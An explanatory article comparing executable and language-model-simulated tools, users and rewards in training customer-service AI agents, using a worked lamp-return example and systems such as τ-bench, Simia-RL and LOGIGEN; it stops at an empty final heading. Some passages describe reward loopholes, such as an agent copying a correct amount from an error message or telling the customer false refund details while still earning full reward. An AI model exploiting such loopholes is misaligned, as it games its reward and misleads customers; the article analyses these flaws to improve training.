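# Simulated versus executable tools and users in the training of AI agents

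## What an agent's training environment contains

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions as well as write text. It acts by calling tools, which are small programs that do things like look up an order, cancel a flight or issue a refund. Companies use such agents in customer service, where the agent also has to talk to a person to find out what they want, and follow the company's written rules on matters such as who can get a refund. Developers train these agents largely by letting them practise. The agent attempts a task in an environment and may earn a reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

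Training an agent on real customers and live accounts would be slow and would do damage, so developers build a substitute environment. They can write the tools as code that runs on a database of invented orders, or they can have a second language model make up the result of each tool call. In either case, a language model usually plays the customer.

Executable environments are expensive to build, which is one reason to simulate them instead. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, cite a price of about $20,000 for a replica of a website. One interviewee put the price of a faithful copy of a product like Slack closer to $300,000. Individual tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) also object that every new environment needs its own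 engineering, and they propose using a language model instead. But an agent learns from whatever its environment returns, including mistakes.

### A customer returns a lamp

Suppose a customer of an online shop bought two things in one order, a lamp for 40 dollars and a kettle for 60, and paid by credit card. She wants to send back the lamp. The shop's business rules require every refund to go to the original payment method, which here means the credit card, although she also keeps a gift card on file. These are the rows of the shop's database that bear on the case:

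| Row | Before | After a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Order line: lamp, 40 dollars | delivered | return requested |
| Refund for this order | no such row | new row: 40 dollars to the credit card |
| Order line: kettle, 60 dollars | delivered | same as before |
| Original payment | 100 dollars, credit card | same as before |
| Gift card balance | 15 dollars | same as before |
| Her address and her other orders | as stored | same as before |
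| Every other customer's data | as stored | same as before |

A correct solution changes one row and adds another, and it is just as important that it leaves all other rows unchanged. An agent that returned the whole order, or put the 40 dollars on the gift card, could still have a friendly conversation and satisfy the customer.

The *state* is the data that the tools read and change. An action is a message the agent writes or a tool call it makes, and a *transition* is the step from one state to the next that an action causes. An *observation* is what the agent gets back, either the text of a tool response or the customer's reply, and it usually shows only a small part of the state. When the agent looks up the order, it receives an observation but doesn't change the state. When it files the return, two rows change, and the agent may see only a one-line confirmation.

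A *trajectory* is the full record of an episode, with its messages, tool calls and tool responses. A good trajectory for the lamp might begin with the customer writing that she wants to return something. The agent asks for her email address, calls a tool that finds her account, calls another that fetches the order, and asks which of the two items she means. She names the lamp. The agent explains that the money will go to her credit card. After she agrees, the agent calls the return tool with the order number, the lamp and the card as arguments. It then confirms the return, and the conversation ends.

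Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of models that predict what an action will do in a text-based world, write the transition as a function:

ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state that the agent can see at step t, aₜ is its action, and M returns a text that describes the state after that action. The survey separates two ways to supply M. In one, M is code together with the machine that runs it. In the other, M is the language model itself, which reads the state and the action and writes what comes next. The agent receives text in both cases, so the difference is easy to miss from its side. Code keeps a stored state, so anyone can open the database afterwards and look for the refund. With a language model there may be no database, in which case the lamp is "returned" only insofar as the earlier text implies it.

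People in the field use the word "environment" differently. Barber and Denain describe vendors who count the grader as part of each task, while in older reinforcement learning terminology the environment includes the reward function. The older, wider sense covers everything the agent deals with: the tools, their data, the user and whatever assigns the reward. It is more useful for comparing kinds of training because a wrong reward can do as much harm as a wrong tool response.

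### How a reward changes the agent

The reward is often a single number given at the end of an attempt. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks. They scored each attempt 1 if the final database was correct and 0 otherwise.

On its own, a 1 carries little information. Perhaps the agent did something clever, or perhaps the task was easy and every attempt would have earned it. The usual remedy is an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems. The agent makes several attempts at one task, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the group's average:

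advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more probable and that of attempts with a negative advantage less so.

Suppose the agent tries the lamp return eight times and gets the database right twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Each success therefore has a stronger effect on the update than each failure. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that task. The people whom Barber and Denain interviewed worry about difficulty for this reason, and several wanted a task to yield at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. For the same reason, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning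 from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, developers often run GRPO with far more attempts per task than they use with related methods. The DeepSeekMath team drew 64 answers to each question, and Li, Inan and colleagues used 16 attempts per task.

Plain GRPO gives the same advantage to every word the agent wrote in an attempt. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a conversation in which the agent asks for a missing date in one turn and repeats a failed search in another. If the conversation succeeds, training encourages both turns equally. The encouragement for the useless search tends to cancel out only over many attempts, because the search also appears in failed ones.

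The training update excludes text that the agent did not write. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, exclude the customer's messages and the raw tool results. An environment can therefore affect what the agent learns only through what the agent reads before its next move and through the reward at the end. If a tool response contains a false order total, the agent learns whatever behaviour happened to earn a reward in that conversation, rather than learning to write false totals, and this may be harder to spot.

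### Why recorded conversations are not enough

Developers can instead use supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect successful trajectories and train the model to predict the agent's part of each, word by word. The model can learn something from a single good trajectory, as Barber and Denain point out, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different outcomes. Fine-tuning is also cheaper to run, and most projects use it before reinforcement learning.

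Training on recorded conversations also requires much less of an environment. Once someone has recorded the lamp conversation, it can be used without the database. Reinforcement learning needs an environment that can respond to anything the agent tries, including mistakes that nobody recorded, such as a refund to a gift card that does not exist. Real code either has a rule for that case or raises an error, while a language model simulating the tool will write some response even without a rule.

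There is some evidence that training on fresh attempts helps. DeepSeekMath compared two ways of training a small model on its own correct answers to mathematics problems. One used only answers the model produced before this training began, while the other kept drawing new answers from the model as it changed. The two methods did about equally well early on, but the second later did clearly better. The problems involved no tools or users, so the result applies to agents only by analogy.

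Zhao and colleagues tested two models on nine groups of customer-service tasks from the τ-bench family and averaged the success rates. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 22.2% before any training, 22.7% after fine-tuning and 34.7% after GRPO on top of that. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 26.6%, 25.4% and 42.5% at the same stages. This isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, since the fine-tuning was only a warm-up for GRPO. In experiments by Li, Inan and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuning on a very large set of invented trajectories brought most of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added a little.

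Training with a simulated user does not always improve an agent. Bao and colleagues trained two models on retail tasks with a cooperative simulated customer. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 46.7% to 53.9%, but the 2-billion-parameter model's score fell from 41.2% to 40.2%.

### Tools, user and reward

An environment for a customer-service agent needs tools that respond when the agent calls them, a user who wants something, and a source of reward. In principle, code, a language model or a person can fill each of these roles.

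A customer played by code would be scripted, with fixed replies, and would fail as soon as the agent asked an unexpected question. This is the main reason developers prefer a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the customer from a private written brief. People can also play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports a study of 165 tasks that put human customers into τ-bench and left the agent and the reward unchanged. People can also provide the reward by rating conversations. A person could even play the tools by typing in what a database would have returned, though hardly for the many thousands of calls in a training run.

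The reward, too, can come from code or a language model. A *state check* is code that compares the final data with the data a correct solution would leave. For the lamp, it would look for the rows in the table above. A *model judge* is a language model that reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent did the task.

Three environments show how differently developers can fill the roles:

| Environment | Tools | User | Reward |
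|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | code that runs on a database | language model | code (state check) |
| Simia-RL, customer service | language model | language model | language model (model judge) |
| Coding sandbox with unit tests | code | none | code (the tests) |

The coding sandbox is the oldest and simplest of the three arrangements. The agent gets a software project with a bug in it and tools to read files, edit them and run commands. It earns its reward if the project's tests pass at the end. In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) name three properties that make code suitable for this: a machine can execute it, people and programs can inspect what happened, and it keeps its state from one step to the next. No one needs to play the user, because the task description contains everything the agent has to know.

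Simia-RL, a system by Li, Inan and colleagues, is at the simulated end of the range. In its customer-service version, one commercial model, OpenAI's o4-mini, writes the tool responses, plays the customer and, at the end, gives a reward of 1 or 0. A single prompt covers the first two jobs by instructing the model to simulate "the human or tool response", whichever the conversation needs next. A second version, for office work with spreadsheets, calendars and email, has no simulated user. The agent gets a written task, and o4-mini provides the tool responses and the reward.

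τ-bench lies in between, and people often misplace it. The common impression is that it simulates its tools. The vocabulary invites the mistake. In Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the announcement of the current version by the company that maintains the benchmark, success depends on correct updates to a "simulated backend database". That database is simulated in the sense that no real shop or bank stands behind it and someone made up the records. The tools themselves are ordinary programs. They look up rows and change them, and the same call on the same data has the same effect every time. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study that uses the benchmark's banking tasks, describes tools that read from and write to a database, and grading that is fully deterministic, with no model judge, for all but one of the 97 tasks. Only the customer is a language model. τ-bench is thus an *executable environment* with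 a simulated user, while Simia-RL has *simulated tools* as well.

The distinction affects how to read results. An agent trained on τ-bench itself cannot have been misled by an invented tool response, so any problems must come from elsewhere, such as the tasks or the simulated user. Sierra's latest version corrects some airline, retail and telecom tasks whose expected actions were wrong or ambiguous. Bao and colleagues could not fix the random seed of their simulated user, so the same agent scored differently when retested, even though the tools behaved identically.

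Simia-RL trains agents on customer-service tasks modelled on τ-bench, with o4-mini simulating the tool responses, but tests them in τ²-bench, the benchmark's second version, where the tools are code. Readers therefore cannot tell from a τ²-bench score alone whether an agent trained with simulated or executable tools.

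## How executable environments compute a reward

τ-bench computes its reward with a state check. So do several newer systems that generate training environments in bulk, although some of them loosen the comparison or combine it with a model judge.

### One episode from start to finish

Before each episode, the environment loads a *snapshot*, a saved copy of the whole database, so every attempt at the lamp return starts from the same data. Each tool call then runs as code on that copy. A call that fails returns an error and does not change the data.

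Attempts that run at the same time must not share data, or one attempt's refund would appear in another's order history. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe Agent World Model, which gives each attempt its own copy of a small database. They ran up to 1,024 copies at each training step and restored the starting data afterwards.

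The episode ends when the simulated user signals that its request has been met, or when the agent runs out of turns. Code then compares the final database with the *target*, a second snapshot, hidden from the agent, that holds the data after a correct solution.

### Counting the rows that differ

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, a system that generates customer-service tasks for training, define the comparison exactly. They start with the number of rows that differ between two snapshots a and b:

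DIFF(a, b) = Σ over all tables T of |rows(T, a) △ rows(T, b)|

△ denotes the rows that appear in only one of the two snapshots, and the bars denote the number of those rows. A new row counts once, but a changed row counts twice because its old and new versions each appear in only one snapshot.

For the lamp, the difference between the starting data and the target is 3. The lamp's order line contributes 2, since it goes from "delivered" to "return requested", and the new refund row contributes 1. The binary reward is then:

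R = 1 if DIFF(final data, target) = 0, and otherwise R = 0

LOGIGEN also has a progress score, which shows how close the data are to the target after each turn t. Write Δ₀ for the difference at the start, which is 3 here, and sₜ for the data after turn t:

Pₜ = 1 − min(DIFF(sₜ, target), Δ₀) / (Δ₀ + ε)

The ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Here are both measures for five ways the lamp conversation could end:

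| What the agent did | Rows that differ from the target | DIFF | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order and stopped | lamp (old and new version), missing refund | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Marked the lamp as returned but paid no refund | missing refund | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Returned the lamp and refunded 40 dollars to the card | none | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Returned the lamp but put the 40 dollars on the gift card | refund (wrong and right version), gift card balance (two versions) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
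| Returned both items and refunded 100 dollars to the card | kettle (two versions), refund (two versions) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The progress score depends on how many rows are wrong, regardless of what those rows mean to the people involved, so the agent that paid no refund scores 0.67 and the one that paid it to the wrong place scores 0. A customer might well rank them the other way round.

The reward for a single step is the change in progress:

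rₜ = Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁ if the call goes through, and rₜ = −λ if it breaks a business rule

LOGIGEN needs the separate penalty λ because a forbidden call leaves the data, and therefore the progress score, unchanged. Its agents have separate tools for each table, so returning the lamp takes two calls. Marking the lamp earns 0.67 and adding the refund earns 0.33.

Zeng and colleagues use the step rewards only to penalize bad steps. They compute the usual GRPO advantage for the whole attempt, then add rₜ on any turn where rₜ is negative. Suppose an agent marks the lamp as returned, puts the money on the gift card, and then repairs its mistake. If this is one of two successes in eight attempts, its advantage is 1.73. The penalty of 0.67 lowers the mistaken turn's advantage to 1.06, so training still encourages the mistake, though less than the other turns. If seven of the eight attempts had succeeded,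 the attempt's advantage would be only 0.38 and the mistaken turn's would be −0.29, so training would discourage the mistake. The correction therefore works best on tasks that the agent can mostly do already.

The progress score cannot detect a wrong change when the agent should change nothing, for example when a customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid. Δ₀ is then 0, so the fraction is also 0 and P stays at 1 even if the agent pays the refund. The binary reward still detects the error, because the final data no longer match the target.

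The comparison also has to leave out some columns. A database typically gives each new refund a number and records the time. Suppose the target contains refund number 501, made on a Monday, and the agent makes the same refund on Tuesday as number 502. If the comparison included every column, the two rows would differ and a perfect solution would earn a reward of 0. LOGIGEN therefore ignores automatically generated keys and timestamps. A date that matters to the business rules, such as the last day for a return, would have to stay in the comparison.

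The formula compares sets, which contain each element only once, so it can miss duplicate actions. If an agent refunds the 40 dollars twice, the two refund rows differ only in their number and time. Without those columns, the rows become the same element, and the double refund would pass. A checker also needs to count identical rows.

### How language models write these environments

τ²-bench has only three environments, which is far too few to train a general agent. There is some evidence on what a larger collection should contain. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, varied the make-up of 458,752 generated tasks and trained 849 models on them. As the amount of data grew, adding new kinds of tools and databases helped more than adding tasks. Writing thousands of databases by hand is hardly practical, so developers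 have language models write them.

Building an environment usually begins with a short description of a business. In LOGIGEN, a language model expands a few business rules, say for a corporate travel portal, into a long document, then uses it to write the *schema*, which defines the database's tables and columns. In Agent World Model, the model first writes ten tasks that people might want done in some application, then designs a database with the tables those tasks need. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing collections of tasks and has a model infer what kind of system each task would need.

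Next the model turns the rules into code. EnvScaler has it build the rules into the tools, which are Python functions. Zeng and colleagues object that if one function lacks a check, the environment may let the agent make a forbidden change. LOGIGEN puts the rules into the database itself as *triggers*, pieces of code that the database runs whenever a tool tries to change a table. In the lamp shop, a trigger could compare each refund with the original payment and reject one that goes to the gift card, whichever tool the agent used.

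The travel portal has a real refund rule of this kind. An employee who cancels a flight within two time steps of booking gets the full price back, and one who cancels later gets half. The agent has to calculate the refund, and a trigger rejects the cancellation if the amount is wrong. The error message gives the correct amount, so without the penalty λ an agent could enter any number and then copy the answer. The written rules don't specify how to round, but the trigger uses integer division, which rounds half of a 301-dollar fare down to 150 dollars. This rounding may not have been intended, but the trigger applies it consistently.

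Other triggers add rows automatically, such as a request for a manager's approval when a flight costs too much. These rows become part of the target, but the agent doesn't have to create them.

Agent World Model then tests the code by running each piece and returning any error message to the language model for another try, up to five times. The success rate was 87 to 88% for the databases, the sample data and the tool code. This testing catches code that crashes, but not tools that run without errors and do the wrong thing.

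EnvScaler also tests whether an environment's tools behave correctly. One language model makes 100 calls to the tools, some deliberately invalid, such as deleting a file that does not exist. A second model reads the tool's code, its response and the change in the data, and judges whether the tool behaved properly. EnvScaler discards any environment in which fewer than 85% of the calls pass, so each of the 191 it keeps may still have mishandled up to 15% of its test calls.

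Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, uses unit tests and a debugging agent for the environments it describes in its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026). More than 95% of its designs became working tools. LOGIGEN has a lower yield, completing 68.5% of its environment designs, 72.8% of its sets of starting data and 99.3% of its tasks. If failures at these stages are unrelated, about half of what it starts becomes a finished task.

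A task can be unsolvable even when its tools work, because the data it needs may be missing. To avoid this, LOGIGEN has two language models act out the task in the live environment, one playing a customer with a goal and the other making the tool calls. The state of the database at the end of their conversation becomes the target, so at least one sequence of tool calls can reach it. LOGIGEN then rewrites the customer's side of the conversation as instructions for the simulated user, leaving out tool names and internal record numbers.

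Meituan's system picks a chain of tools that depend on one another, fills in the data they need and has a model write a task around the chain. It then adds tools to make the environment more complex, but only if the existing data meets their requirements. Its engineers explain that careless additions can make the database inconsistent, which can cause even a correct series of calls to fail. *ScaleEnv*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also tests its generated tools and databases before assembling them into solvable tasks.

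The last piece is the checker, and here the systems differ most:

| System | Environments | Tasks | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOGIGEN | more than 2,000 | more than 20,000 | comparison with a target database |
| Agent World Model | 1,000 | 10,000 | model judge that also reads the results of check code |
| EnvScaler | 191 | about 7,000 | share of check functions passed |
| LongCat | more than 10,000 | one per environment | list of conditions that a solution must meet |

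In EnvScaler, a language model breaks each task into conditions and writes a small function to test each condition against the final data. For the lamp, the functions might check that the lamp is marked as returned, that a 40-dollar refund exists, that the refund went to the credit card, and that the kettle is still marked as delivered. The reward is the share of functions that return "true".

An agent that put the money on the gift card would earn 0.75 under this scheme and 0 under LOGIGEN's. If the other attempts in its group scored lower, training would encourage that choice. An agent that did nothing would earn 0.25, because the kettle was marked as delivered from the start. The functions also test only what their author thought of. If the agent changed the customer's address by mistake, none of the four functions would detect it, but a comparison of all rows would.

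### Correct work that earns nothing

A full comparison has the opposite weakness, since it accepts only one outcome. Suppose the customer wants to exchange her lamp and would be happy with either of two others. If the target contains the first, an agent that orders the second earns 0. An agent also earns 0 if it enters "no longer needed" as the reason for a return and the target has "changed her mind". The task writer has to write a brief that leaves only one correct result, or leave columns like the return reason out of the comparison.

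LOGIGEN's published example suggests how easily this goes wrong. The simulated user plays a company director who wants a business-class flight for under 500 dollars and a hotel for around 250, and who asks the agent for options. But the database has no table of available flights and no hotel prices, so the agent has to supply the flight code and the cost itself when it books. A sensible booking would match the target only by luck, unless the comparison also leaves out the flight code and cost. Most LOGIGEN tasks can't have this problem, because a strong model that Zeng and colleagues used to produce example conversations succeeded 74.2% of the time.

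Bugs are another cause of false negatives, meaning rewards withheld from successful work. They are also common. Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 environments from their own system and 100 from EnvScaler:

| | Agent World Model | EnvScaler |
|---|---|---|
| Environments with at least one bug, according to GPT-5.1 | 74% | 88% |
| The same, according to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83% | 83% |
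| Tasks that a fault makes impossible, according to GPT-5.1 | 14.0% | 57.1% |
| The same, according to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.5% | 46.8% |

These figures come from the developers of one of the two systems, who used language models to do the counting. Many of the bugs affect only unusual inputs. Song and colleagues report much better results for EnvScaler, with average code-quality scores above 8.5, and their scores also came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two results are partly compatible, because Song and colleagues checked whether each tool did what its description said, and a set of working tools can still lack the one that a task requires.

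Impossible tasks are difficult to tell from hard ones by looking at rewards. The agents that Wang and colleagues trained failed every attempt at between 24% and 28% of the training tasks in Agent World Model. The researchers take this as a sign that the tasks are challenging, but some of those tasks are probably broken.

Benchmarks that people wrote carefully have had similar trouble. Wang and colleagues point out that τ²-bench, the web-browsing benchmark WebArena and the programming benchmark SWE-bench all needed revisions to correct wrong verdicts.

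Agent World Model uses both code and a model judge to compute the reward. The code compares the database before and after the episode and lists the relevant changes. The judge then uses this list and the trajectory to choose one of four verdicts. The reward is 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one, and 0 for an agent error or an environment error.

Wang and colleagues describe a case in which an agent had to create a routine in an application. The two snapshots looked identical, so code alone would have reported a failure, but the judge concluded from the trajectory that the request had succeeded and no further change was necessary. In another case, a faulty tool call led an agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to it. Every later call succeeded, so a judge with only the trajectory could easily have approved the work. The check code showed that the original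 event had not changed.

The second case is more convincing. In the first, the judge relied on the conversation over the database, and a judge that does this too readily will also count work as done when it was not. When Wang and colleagues tested the judges' consistency, GPT-5.1 gave the same verdict on whether the task was completed in all five readings for 90.8% of 100 trajectories. But a judge can be consistently wrong. Better evidence for the design is that agents trained with the combined reward did at least as well on every benchmark as those trained with the code or the judge alone.

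### Faulty work that earns full reward

A state check can also produce false positives, which are rewards for failed work. The simplest kind occurs when the right outcome is to leave the data unchanged. An agent that correctly refuses a forbidden refund earns a reward of 1, but so does one that crashes, writes nonsense or never replies.

More often, the agent changes the right rows but breaks a rule in the process. The business rules for LOGIGEN's travel portal require the agent to confirm the customer's identity, summarise any change before making it and wait for an explicit yes. An agent that books the flight without asking leaves the same rows as one that follows the rules. Triggers can't detect the violation because they run inside the database and have no access to the conversation.

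The check also doesn't cover what the agent tells the customer. The agent could refund 40 dollars to the credit card and then write that the money is on her gift card, or that she will receive 60 dollars. The reward would still be 1, because the database would be correct. People who have played the customer in τ-bench sometimes disagree with its reward.

One database may not be enough to tell a right procedure from a wrong one. The shop's rule is to refund the original payment method, but suppose an agent has learned to refund the credit card whenever the customer has one on file. Both procedures produce the same rows for the customer with the lamp, so even the strictest check of that customer's data can't reveal the error. They produce different rows for a customer who has a credit card on file but paid with a gift card.

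Testing the agent on more customers helps catch a faulty procedure, but it takes a fair number. A procedure that gives the wrong result for a share q of customers passes n randomly chosen cases with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If it is wrong for one customer in five, it still passes ten cases about 11% of the time.

It is more efficient to choose data on which wrong procedures fail, as LOGIGEN does. If a rule sets a limit of N, the starting data contain N − 1 items. The travel portal allows three flights per trip, so a trip might start with two. An agent that never checks the limit could book one more flight, but the next booking would fail. LOGIGEN also adds plausible wrong options and customers whose circumstances conflict with what they want. Szot and colleagues may have found varied databases so useful partly because wrong procedures fail on some of them, although their result doesn't show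 which errors the variety removed.

### What construction costs and what is hard to rebuild

Generating an environment is cheap once the system exists. Wang and colleagues paid about $57 in model fees per hundred environments, including ten tasks for each. An EnvScaler environment costs about a dollar, three quarters of which goes to the 100 test calls, and each task adds six cents. In LOGIGEN, an environment with its starting data and one task costs about 4 yuan, or roughly 60 US cents.

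Barber and Denain's figure of $20,000 for a replica of a website is tens of thousands of times higher, but a replica has to behave like a particular product, screens included. The generated environments are invented businesses that an agent reaches only through tool calls, and nobody checks them against a real company's systems. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the business logic a language model generates may differ from that of real businesses.

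Running the environments also costs money. Meituan runs up to 32,000 of them at once on about 400 machines, and the judge in Agent World Model adds about $1.80 per training step.

The method suits services whose relevant state fits entirely into tables, such as shops, booking systems and project trackers. Web search is much harder because its state is more or less the entire web, and there is no target database to compare with. EnvScaler offers little support for it. Wang and colleagues left out news sites and other services that people mainly read, logins, and anything that requires clicking through pages. Their tasks also don't involve conversations with a customer.

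Executable environments can include websites. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes InfiniteWeb, which generates working sites along with tasks and reward code, and AutoWebWorld, which models a site as a fixed set of states with known moves between them, so a program can list and check the possible routes.

Real services also respond slowly, lose connections and fail in undocumented ways. EnvScaler models none of this. Meituan's engineers studied such faults and added them to their environments, starting with mild ones and making them worse as training went on.

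## How a language model stands in for tools

A simulated tool exists only as a description. A language model, the *simulator*, answers calls to the tool. It has no database, so it must infer the effects of earlier calls from another source.

### What the simulator reads and writes

Li, Inan and colleagues published the prompts behind Simia-RL, in which o4-mini simulates everything except the agent. For customer service, o4-mini receives the business rules, each tool's name, purpose and arguments, the conversation so far, and the agent's latest message. It also receives a *reference conversation*, a recorded example of what real tool responses look like. The prompt can reach 60,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 45,000 English words.

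If the agent makes a malformed tool call, o4-mini returns an error message. For a valid call, o4-mini should use a related result from the reference conversation or, if there is none, "generate reasonable results". When the agent writes to the customer instead of calling a tool, o4-mini writes the customer's reply, following the flow of the reference conversation. When the task is over, it writes an end marker.

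Simia-RL runs without a database, but its reference conversations come from APIGen-MT, a collection of about 5,000 airline and retail conversations that an earlier project produced with executable tools and a database.

In an example from Li, Inan and colleagues, an agent requests the details of a customer with the ID nina_cho_7712, but the reference conversation contains no such call. The simulator writes in its reasoning that the call is missing, turns to the rules and to some reservation details it already has, and concludes that other fields "can be filled with plausible data". It then returns a complete profile, with an email address, a home at 123 Main St in New York, a date of birth in March 1990, a credit card, a regular membership and one reservation number. The agent cannot tell which of these details the conversation had already established.

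The lamp return would go much the same way. Suppose the reference conversation is about someone else's desk:

| The agent's tool call | What the text so far settles | What the simulator has to invent |
|---|---|---|
| Find the account by email | the email address | her name, her address, the cards on file |
| Fetch the order | the account, and that she wants to return something | the lamp, the kettle, both prices, the payment method |
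| Return the lamp to the credit card | the item, the price, the card | only the wording of a confirmation |
| Fetch the order again | everything, including that the lamp is now "return requested" | nothing |

Early in a conversation, the simulator can invent almost any answer to a tool call. By the last call, only one answer is right, and the simulator has to find it by rereading the earlier conversation.

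The third call is hard to simulate if the agent names the gift card. The business rules forbid that refund, but real software might either reject the call or carry it out and leave the agent responsible for following the rule. In an executable environment, the code determines which happens, whereas o4-mini has to produce a result without code that specifies how this shop's software behaves.

Li, Inan and colleagues run o4-mini at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at 1.0 the same prompt can easily produce different responses. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, but here those attempts may not start from the same data. The lamp might cost 40 dollars in one attempt and 55 in another, or be too old to return in a third, unless the reference conversation fixes these details. Some of the difference in reward between attempts may then come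 from details the simulator generated instead of the agent's choices.

### One verdict for the whole episode

At the end, o4-mini receives a new prompt with the business rules and the complete conversation, writes out its reasoning and gives a score of 1 or 0. It must consider whether the agent understood the task, followed the rules, formatted its tool calls correctly and handled the responses properly. An agent that completes the customer's request but breaks a rule scores 0, even if a state check would miss the violation.

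The prompt for this verdict includes neither the reference conversation nor any target. If the simulator has confirmed a refund to the gift card, the judge can catch the mistake only by noticing that the confirmation conflicts with the rules. Taken literally, the formatting rule gives 0 to an agent that makes one malformed call, reads the error message and then does everything right, although τ-bench would give that agent 1.

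In the office version of Simia-RL, the prompt contains the task's data, so the simulator has less to invent than in the customer-service version. It returns "true" or "false" for whether the action succeeded, along with a sentence or two on what happened. Li, Inan and colleagues emphasise that a language model can simulate an environment without the real data, and the customer-service version is the better evidence for that.

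### Writing the whole conversation at once

The same team's Simia-SFT produces conversations for supervised fine-tuning. GPT-5 or o4-mini reads one recorded conversation, the tool specifications and the rules, and writes a new conversation in a single pass, including the customer's messages, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls and the responses. Simia-SFT expanded the 5,000 APIGen-MT conversations to 90,000, and 76 office tasks to 30,000.

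A language model first discards recorded examples that are incomplete or illogical. Code then repairs broken formatting and removes conversations that call nonexistent tools. This code doesn't check whether a refund has the right amount, and Li, Inan and colleagues acknowledge that the data can only be as correct as the model that wrote them.

When a language model writes a whole interaction in one pass, it writes the tool call and then the response to it, so it can make the two fit. But an agent in use has to deal with responses it did not expect.

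### Where the state lives

Simia-RL keeps the state only in the conversation history. Other systems keep it elsewhere, and the differences show up when the agent returns the lamp and then looks up the order a second time:

| Where the simulator finds the state | Example | What the second lookup depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | a stateless simulator, built for comparison | chance: the simulator may invent a different order |
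| In saved responses | SynthAgent | the first lookup, so the lamp is still "delivered" |
| In the conversation history | Simia-RL | whether the simulator takes the return into account |
| In a log of calls to each application | SimSAT | the same, but with less text to read and a second check |
| In a separate record | a simulator with a state tracker | whether the tracker recorded the return |

SynthAgent's saved responses solve the problem of attempts that start from different data, because every attempt that makes the same call gets the same answer. But saving responses also freezes the data, which makes it a poor fit for tasks that are meant to change something. Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), who built both the stateless simulator and SimSAT, describe this weakness in *Simulate to Generalize*. Agents that learned from the stateless simulator's responses did worse than those that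 learned from SimSAT's in all 28 comparisons, which shows that a simulator's memory matters.

SimSAT starts with only the names of twelve fields, such as finance and travel. Language models use these to invent 65 applications with 1,062 tools, and then to write tasks. A strong "teacher" agent attempts each task while the simulator answers its tool calls. The simulator's prompt contains the tool's specification, the arguments, the task, a virtual user's name and contact details, the date, and the earlier calls to the same application with their responses.

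In one published example, the user wants to remove everything that costs more than 20 dollars from a food-delivery cart. When the agent first retrieves the cart, the simulator invents five items with a total of 126 dollars. The agent removes a ribeye and a salmon, and the simulator returns a lower total each time. When the agent retrieves the cart again, it contains exactly the other three items. All the totals are right to the cent if the sales tax is 8.5%.

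Lee and colleagues add checks before and after the simulator responds. Before each call reaches the simulator, ordinary code checks the arguments and returns an error if one is missing or has the wrong type. Code then checks the format of the simulator's response. If the call only reads data, the same model, given a second prompt, checks whether the response agrees with the earlier calls, and the simulator tries again if it doesn't. The episode ends if the simulator doesn't produce an acceptable response within a fixed number of tries.

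When a call changes data, the simulator's response only has to be correctly formatted. Lee and colleagues reason that such responses are mostly short acknowledgements. But if the simulator confirms a return that it should have refused, the mistake enters the log, and later lookups must agree with it to pass their check.

Keeping a separate log for each application shortens the prompt and stops details from leaking between applications, but it also prevents applications from reliably sharing facts. If the agent refunds a lamp in the shop and then opens the customer's banking app, the simulator's log for the bank doesn't include the refund.

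A log only lists what happened, so the simulator has to work out the result. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), which simulates computer sessions, adds a *state tracker* that writes the result down. After each step, it updates a structured record with facts the session has shown. If the record doesn't mention a file, the simulator must treat the file as unknown and can't report it missing for that reason alone. The lamp shop would need the same rule, because the record wouldn't mention the customer's gift card until someone asked about it, even if she had one.

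Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used a tool simulator on a large scale. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the simulator "maintains and updates state after each tool execution", so the effects of a call persist. The report doesn't specify what form that state takes. The simulator also introduces controlled randomness, so some calls fail or only partly succeed. Its tools came from more than 3,000 real specifications on GitHub and more than 20,000 invented by language models.

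The Kimi team used these simulated conversations for supervised fine-tuning, after a model judge removed those that failed a written list of criteria. For programming, where the team considered authenticity crucial, it used real sandboxes that run the code, both for fine-tuning data and for reinforcement learning. Kimi K2 is therefore good evidence that a leading developer found simulated tools useful, but not that the developer trusted them to provide rewards.

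### Training a model to be the simulator

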